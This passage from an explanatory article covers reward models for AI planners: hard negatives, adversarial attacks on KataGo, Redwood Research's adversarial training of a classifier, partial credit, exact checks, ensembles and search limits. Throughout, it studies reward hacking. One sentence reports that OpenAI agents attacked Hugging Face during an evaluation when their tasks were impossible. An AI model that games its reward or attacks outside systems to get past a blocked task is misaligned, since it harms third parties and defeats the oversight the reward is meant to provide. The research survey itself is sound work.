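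Pisano and Navigli left out problems that need very long plans, and the average optimal plan in their data has about eight steps. They report that adding their data to PRM800K and to a dataset with Monte Carlo labels produced better reward models than those datasets alone, especially on tests outside mathematics. This supports training on planning problems in general, but it doesn't separate the effect of hard negatives from the effects of exact labels, finer scores and more varied tasks.

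### From better scores to better results

A reward model that detects more mistakes should improve search, and some of these studies tested this. Agrawal and colleagues used PRISM to guide beam search and best-of-N selection in mathematics and programming. They report improvements over the original reward model of up to 22% with beam search and 33% with best-of-N. The gains were particularly large when the solutions came from a Llama model rather than one in the same family as the reward model.

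These searches combined the scores of solutions with the same final answer. Planners usually lack this safeguard, so the gain might be different for them.

Training a small language model against PRISM gave mixed results. Accuracy on school word problems was 42.5%, compared with 31.2% after training against the original reward model. On competition problems from the MATH dataset it was 15.8% instead of 14.2%, but on two other sets it was slightly lower. The published comparison doesn't include the language model's accuracy before training, so it doesn't show how much training against either reward model improved accuracy.

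Lee and colleagues tested RoboReward by training a real robot arm on two unfamiliar tasks, with rewards from a person, RoboReward or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model for robotics. They then measured the arm's success rate over 20 trials of each task.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
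| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

The improvement over no further training is too large to be chance in 20 trials, but the gap between RoboReward and the person is less certain. No robot trained with a version of RoboReward without the artificial failures, so the experiment can't show how much those failures helped.

In three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a strong correlation, 0.83, between a reward model's accuracy and the robot's success after training, whereas Tien and colleagues had found accuracy an unreliable guide to that success. The results may be compatible, because Lee and colleagues compared a reward model at different stages of its training, when its accuracy varied widely, while Tien and colleagues found exceptions among models that were all over 98% accurate.

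The simulations also support giving near-misses partial credit in some cases. Robots learned faster from a five-point progress score than from a learned judgment of success or failure. A robot that is still practising can use partial credit to improve its next attempt, but a planner choosing one plan to carry out needs a prediction of whether that plan will work.

CounterAlign comes closer to isolating the effect of hard negatives on task success. Kondoh and colleagues trained a robot policy on demonstrations in simulation, then tested it on four groups of tasks in which the objects were in new positions or the task itself had changed. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the policy learns from existing recordings without trying new actions. The results below are averages of the eight published success rates.

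| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| Imitating the demonstrations | 26% |
| Offline reinforcement learning, no mismatched examples | 34% |
| The same, with mismatched examples for the reward model | 39% |
| The same, with changed instructions also used to estimate future reward | 41% |

Kondoh and colleagues achieved more than half of the total improvement before adding any mismatched examples. Adding them raised the average by about another 5 points, but this version also discouraged the reward model from giving extreme scores. Without that change, the average with mismatched examples was only about 35%. The examples seem to help when the training can use them well, though differences of a few points could also come from variation between training runs.

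On a real robot, the full method beat imitation on all four tasks, with an average success rate of 63% compared with 48%. Each method had only ten trials per task, and the robot tests did not include a version of the method without the mismatched examples. In simulated tests that changed only the objects' appearance or the wording of the instruction, the method made little difference overall. The policy could often succeed in those tests by repeating actions it had already learned, so rewarding it for following the exact instruction added little.

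## Limits of hard negatives, and other defences

Most tests of hard negatives use mistakes of the same general kinds as those in the training data, so they don't show whether a reward model that rejects known mistakes will also reject new versions of them. The most thorough experiments on this come from the board game Go.

### Patching a Go program

KataGo plays Go far better than any person. Its value network estimates the chance of winning from a position, much as a reward model scores a partial plan. A tree search uses these estimates to choose moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers, programs whose only purpose is to beat KataGo.

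The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by tricking it into ending the game too early. The same attacker lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo with a rule to prevent this. A second attacker, trained against the version with the rule, found a different weakness.

A player captures stones in Go by surrounding them completely. The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's value network typically put its chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. This resembles a reward model's high score for the wrong-key plan, because nearly everything in the position favours KataGo except the one fact that decides the game. The attacker loses to amateurs, and training it took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

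Searching more positions per move helped KataGo, but it still lost most games. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. Searching ten million positions takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. KataGo's search follows the exact rules of Go, so looking further ahead can correct a bad estimate.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where this attack was under way, which is much like training on hard negatives. By May 2023, the attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo that searched only 32 positions per move. But after the attacker trained further against the patched versions, it won 47% of 400 games with a slightly different form of the same attack, even though KataGo then searched 4,096 positions per move.

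In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was KataGo's continued training on known attacks. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses in KataGo and KataGo then trained against it. The third was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's. They trained new attackers against each defence.

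| Defence | Type of attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on known attacks, to December 2023 | A new trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Training on known attacks, to May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, attacker trained separately | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, same separate attacker | Ring | 4,096 | 4% |
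| Different type of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. The new ring attacks differed in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. People can defend against all of these versions about equally easily, so KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular rings rather than rings in general. Similarly, a reward model trained on thousands of plans with the wrong room number might still accept a plan that takes the key to room 12 of the building next door.

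The defences did increase the computing needed for an attack. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but almost none at 4,096. Wang, Gleave and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might eventually mean that exploiting KataGo takes too much computing. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

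A similar pattern appeared in a program that corrects errors in quantum computers. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training the program against an attacker cut the attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but a retrained attacker then found a new weakness.

Bad labels can't explain the Go results, because the rules determine exactly who won each game. But these attackers trained for a long time to find weaknesses in one opponent, and a planner that samples 16 plans from a language model does no such training. The results are more relevant to a planner that has trained against the reward model's scores.

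### Making errors harder to find

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran an early test of how much such training helps with text. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), a language model continued short stories, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which someone got hurt. The team trained the classifier on examples that had fooled it. Contractors wrote some of these unaided and some with a tool that helped them rewrite text, and others were automatic rewordings of earlier examples.

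Contractors with the tool needed 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the retrained one. On ordinary continuations, the estimated share of injuries that got through fell from 0.003% to 0.002%, within the margin of error. Redwood later said its first account of these results had been too positive.

Critics pointed out that doubling the effort is a small gain for a project that aimed for near-perfect reliability. The team replied that the classifier was small, with 304 million parameters, and had been trained on only about 4,900 tool-assisted examples. Encouragingly, later classifiers resisted most of the examples written to fool earlier ones, while earlier classifiers failed on most of those written to fool later ones, so the patches didn't seem to create many new weaknesses.

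One argument made in 2026 is that patching exploits one at a time can't succeed in the long run. On this view, reward hacking is the normal result of training a model to maximise an imperfect reward, because the behaviour that earns the most reward isn't quite the behaviour people want. Longer and more open-ended tasks offer more ways to exploit the difference, and the search that finds them gets stronger every year.

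One proposed defence is to train the reward model and the planner against each other so that both improve. According to the argument, this should help for a while, but the planner can get unlimited scores from the reward model, while the reward model has only limited information about what people want, and more computing power doesn't add to that information.

Under the same argument, patches can still work very well in the short term, and current systems are far from the theoretical limit. Its main example is OpenAI agents' attack on the company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. The agents had received tasks that were impossible because files were missing. Anyone asked about the attack would have called it wrong, so preventing it required no new information about human values.

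Even an incomplete patch can be enough for a planner with a limited search. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of its plans fails but outscores every valid one, and a patch halves that rate.

| Plans in the search | Chance of including such a plan before the patch | Chance after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99% |

Halving the rate halves the risk for the small search but barely reduces it for the largest. Ten patches that each halve the rate would cut it by a factor of about 1,000 and reduce the risk for the largest search to about 1%. The Go results suggest that each further halving may take more work than the last.

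### The cost of rejecting near-misses

Stricter training can also make a reward model reject good plans. Suppose a training set has 10,000 valid plans and 10,000 hard negatives. In 100 of the valid plans, the robot brings the wrong key but the caretaker unlocks the door. If the procedure that generates the negatives treats any wrong key as a failure, it might also produce 300 plans like these and label them all as failures. Only 3% of the negatives would be mislabelled, but the training set would contain three rejected plans of this kind for every accepted one, so the reward model would learn to reject them.

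The model is most likely to wrongly reject unusual valid plans, because the data contains few correct examples of them to outweigh the bad labels. In the earlier PRISM experiment, the model rejected three times as many correct steps after retraining, even though most of the labels were sound.

The harm from rejecting valid plans depends on how easily the planner can find another. Redwood's filter blocked more than half of all continuations, yet raters preferred the unfiltered ones only about 51% of the time. The strictness barely reduced quality, since a story can continue in many acceptable ways. On a hard planning task where one plan in a thousand is valid, rejecting half of the valid plans doubles the average number of attempts needed, from about 1,000 to 2,000.

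The third drawback arises when a planner learns from its own attempts. If every failure gets a reward of 0, the planner learns no more from a plan with nine good steps out of ten than from one with ten random steps. At the start of training on a hard task, every attempt may fail, and the planner then learns nothing.

### Three ways to use a failed attempt

Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, gave invalid plans a graded reward. They trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on formal planning problems. A plan that passed the validator VAL earned 1. For an invalid plan, the reward was the length of the longest unbroken run of steps it shared with a known correct plan, divided by the length of the correct plan.

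The wrong-key parcel plan differs from the correct one only at step 3, so their longest shared run is steps 4 to 10 and the plan gets a reward of 0.7. If the only mistake were at step 5, the longest shared run would be five steps and the reward 0.5. The reward therefore depends on where the mistake is, not how serious it is. It also relies on a single reference plan, so a nearly correct plan that takes a different route gets a low reward.

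On problems needing 17 to 32 actions, reinforcement learning with this reward raised the share of valid plans from 34.8% to 41.5%. Training the model to imitate correct plans for the same problems raised it only to 37.7%. The share of plans whose actions were all possible, whether or not they reached the goal, rose from 42.3% to 51.3%. Huang and colleagues didn't train a model with rewards of only 0 and 1, so the results don't show how much the partial credit contributed.

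Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, gave one known near-miss a fixed reward. They trained a model on a single competition problem, which asks how many pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy

12x² − xy − 6y² = 0

The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). One factor is zero for 67 pairs and the other for 51, but both counts include the pair (0, 0), so the answer is 117. The correct answer earned 1. A solver who forgets to subtract the duplicate gets 118, which earned 0.6. For any other answer, a language model judged which of five intermediate results the solution had reached, and awarded 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25 for those results.

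The original model solved the problem 3.9% of the time. Training that rewarded only the correct answer raised this to 10.2%, while training with partial credit raised it to 92.2%. However, the experiment used a single problem, and the reward was built around its known solution. The result shows that well-chosen partial credit can help a model find a solution it rarely produces, but it doesn't show that anyone could design such rewards for thousands of planning tasks.

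Clay and colleagues gave later results higher rewards because a model has little incentive to continue if stopping early brings nearly the same reward. Suppose a planner can settle for a near-miss with a reward of 0.6, or try for a complete solution and get 1 if it succeeds and 0.3 if it fails. Trying has the higher expected reward only if it succeeds more than 43% of the time. If the reward for the near-miss were 0.9, that threshold would rise to 86%.

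One of their models, which they had first trained to avoid the correct answer, may have got stuck this way. With partial credit, its average reward climbed to about 0.6, but it never gave the right answer in the final test. The answer 118 earns a reward of 0.6, but so does a solution with all five intermediate results, and the published results don't show which the model was producing. In a simpler task, where a model had to reproduce a film quotation exactly, credit for similar wording helped a model that rarely produced the quotation but slightly hurt one that already produced it fairly often, probably because a close approximation earned nearly as much reward.

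SCOPE, the method in *Recycling Failures* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), repairs the near-miss instead of giving it a reward. It uses a process reward model to find the first step scoring below 0.5 in a failed mathematics solution. It keeps everything before that step and has a stronger model write the rest. The model in training then learns from the repaired solution. For the parcel plan, SCOPE would ideally keep the first two steps and replace everything from "Take the key to room 13" onwards.

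The table compares average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems after different kinds of training, each starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 39.2% |
| The same, with step scores added to the reward | 37.7% |
| Failed solutions replaced entirely | 43.4% |
| Failed solutions repaired by a 32-billion-parameter model | 44.6% |
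| Failed solutions repaired by DeepSeek-R1 (SCOPE) | 46.6% |

Adding the step scores to the reward made the model slightly worse, but using the same reward model to decide where to cut a solution made it better. A bad cut probably does less harm than a bad reward because the stronger model can still correct the solution. However, SCOPE needs a stronger model, which a team working at the frontier may not have.

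The reward model's errors still affect which failed solution SCOPE repairs for each problem, because SCOPE chooses partly by how much of the solution the reward model rated as correct. If the reward model rates the wrong key at step 3 as correct and marks an error only at step 6, when the key won't turn, the plan appears to have five good steps instead of two. SCOPE would then favour it over a plan whose mistake the reward model marked immediately, and the stronger model would have to send the robot back to the caretaker.

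### Learning from a plan and accepting it

Partial credit is useful for learning because the planner can use it to identify which failures are worth building on. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding that robots learned faster from progress scores.

Partial credit is less useful for deciding whether to carry out a plan. Suppose a planner writes 16 candidates and each has a 5% chance of being valid. In 44% of cases none is valid, and a planner that always picks the highest-scoring candidate will carry out a failing plan, probably a near-miss. Partial credit doesn't prevent this because it only ranks the failures. The planner needs a separate test that can reject every candidate.

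Huang et al. and Clay et al. both kept the two roles apart by reserving a reward of 1 for plans or answers that pass an exact check. A planner could use the graded score to decide which partial plans to extend and the exact check to decide whether to act.

### Exact checks

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed a general design along these lines in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. A language model writes a plan and a set of critics checks it. Some critics are exact programs such as VAL, while others assess style or preference and may be language models. If a critic finds a fault, the system adds a description of it to the prompt and the language model tries again. The system returns a plan only when the critics accept it, so if the exact critics are correct and complete, it never returns an invalid plan.

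The earlier Blocksworld experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues, where GPT-4 checked its own plans, also tested an exact critic, VAL. With VAL checking, 88 of the 100 final plans were valid, compared with 55 with GPT-4. The system ended without a valid plan on the other 12 problems, but VAL's checks showed that it had failed on them.

A reward model can still avoid many runs of the exact check, as in the earlier example where 32% of the accepted plans were valid. It avoids fewer if its scores don't take room numbers into account, because the plans it selects may all contain the same wrong key.

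The main difficulty is building the check. Someone has to describe every action and condition formally, or build a simulator that is accurate where it matters, and for many real tasks nobody has done so. The check also covers only what its description includes. If the goal is only that the parcel ends up in room 12, a plan that breaks down the door to get it there will pass.

If there is no simulator, the alternative is to try the plan out. This works well for code in an isolated environment, but badly when a key might snap in the lock. A robot can also check conditions as it goes, for example by reading the number on the key before it leaves the caretaker's office. That check stops the wrong-key plan at step 3 without a better reward model.

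When a task is impossible, every candidate plan is a near-miss or worse. One proposal, from the 2026 argument against patching, is to let an agent appeal by submitting evidence that the task can't be done, along with its estimated probability that the appeal will succeed. Its reward for appealing depends on how accurate that estimate is, so it gains nothing by making confident false claims. If the caretaker had lost the key to room 12, the robot could report the empty hook instead of choosing the most convincing bad plan. Nobody has yet published a test of this proposal.

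### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models that score the same plan. If their errors are independent, averaging the scores of four models halves the typical error. In the earlier example, where a valid plan had to beat ten near-misses, this would raise its chance of winning from 32% to 66%.

A pessimistic planner uses the lowest score in the ensemble, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose three reward models score the parcel plans as follows:

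| Plan | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right key | 7.0 | 6.8 | 7.1 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| Wrong key | 7.9 | 7.8 | 5.5 | 7.07 | 5.5 |

Only model C detects the wrong key. The average still favours the wrong plan, but the lowest score favours the right one.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested these methods on language-model answers, using a larger reward model as a stand-in for people's true preferences. Pessimistic scoring almost eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-N selection. It also reduced over-optimisation in reinforcement learning, and adding a small penalty for drifting from the original model prevented it.

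But ensembles help only when their members make different mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all the members shared some errors. Ensembles worked better when their members were trained separately from the start than when they were copies of one language model that differed only in the last stage of training. That makes a good ensemble expensive, since most teams start from a single existing model.

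If none of the three models can distinguish the key that opens room 12 from the wrong one, all three will give the wrong-key plan a high score, and their agreement will look like confidence. Pessimism also penalises unusual valid plans, which the models are likely to score differently.

A more ambitious version assigns a probability to every reward function people might plausibly have in mind, and chooses plans that do well on average across them. This would avoid a plan that is slightly better under one reward function and disastrous under the others. However, someone has to decide which reward functions to include, and the right one may not be among them.

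### Penalties for unfamiliar plans

Reinforcement learning for language models usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the form that Clay and colleagues give, training maximises the average of

score ÷ c − KL

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. A larger c gives the score less influence. The best solution makes the probability of each plan proportional to

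original probability × e^(score ÷ c)

Suppose the original model writes the valid parcel plan 1% of the time and a plan to lower the parcel from the roof one time in a million, but the reward model scores the roof plan 10 points higher. With c = 2, the trained model writes the roof plan about one-seventieth as often as the valid plan. With c = 1, it writes the roof plan about twice as often. A strong enough penalty can therefore keep bizarre plans rare even when the reward model badly overrates them.

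The same formula shows why the penalty does little to reduce near-misses. If the original model writes the wrong-key plan 10% of the time and the valid plan 1% of the time, and both get the same score, the wrong-key plan stays ten times as common for any value of c. The penalty also discourages valid plans that the original model rarely writes, and on hard tasks those may be the only valid plans.

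### Limits on the search

A planner can also search less. The simplest way is to keep N small in best-of-N selection, testing several values and stopping before the results get worse. This requires an exact check on at least a sample of tasks, because the reward model's own scores keep rising as N grows.

Another method, *quantilization*, picks a plan at random from the top-scoring candidates instead of taking the highest-scoring one. Choosing from the top tenth can't make any plan more than ten times as likely as it was in the original sample. In the unpatched example above, keeping the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans has a 63% chance of picking an overrated one, while choosing at random from the top tenth has at most a 1% chance.

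Near-misses are usually too common for a random choice among the top-scoring plans to work. If 1% of the candidates are valid and 10% are near-misses, the top 100 out of 1,000 contain at most 10 valid plans, so a random choice from them succeeds at most 10% of the time, even with a perfect ranking. Narrowing the choice to the top 10 removes that ceiling but loses some of the protection against overrated plans. The argument against aiming for a high grade goes further, because following it would mean giving up the search for the highest score altogether.

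### Why DeepSeek set process reward models aside

Developers also have to consider the work of maintaining a learned score. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) lists process reward models among the company's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, judging whether a step is correct is difficult, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive at large scale. Third, a learned reward model leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing and complicates the whole process.

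For mathematics and programming problems, DeepSeek instead rewarded answers that passed rule-based checks. The report acknowledges that process reward models are good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but its main objection is that their benefits in large-scale training didn't justify the extra computation. The report is therefore weak evidence against using one for best-of-N selection. It also gives no measurements from the failed attempt, though the failure is consistent with the drop that Ren and colleagues found after adding step scores to the reward.

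DeepSeek still used a learned reward for some of its training. According to the version of the R1 paper published in *Nature* later that year, it used a model of human preferences for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because using it for longer risked reward hacking.

In November 2025, DeepSeek returned to learned grading with *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a model that writes mathematical proofs. Checking the final answer isn't enough for a proof, so the team trained a language model to find faults and award 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one that is sound overall but has minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Because a grader could give the right mark while inventing faults, another check tests whether the faults it lists are real. As the proof-writing model improves, the team uses more computing to label its hardest new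 proofs and retrains the grader on them. The R1 report had counted the same need for extra computing against process reward models.
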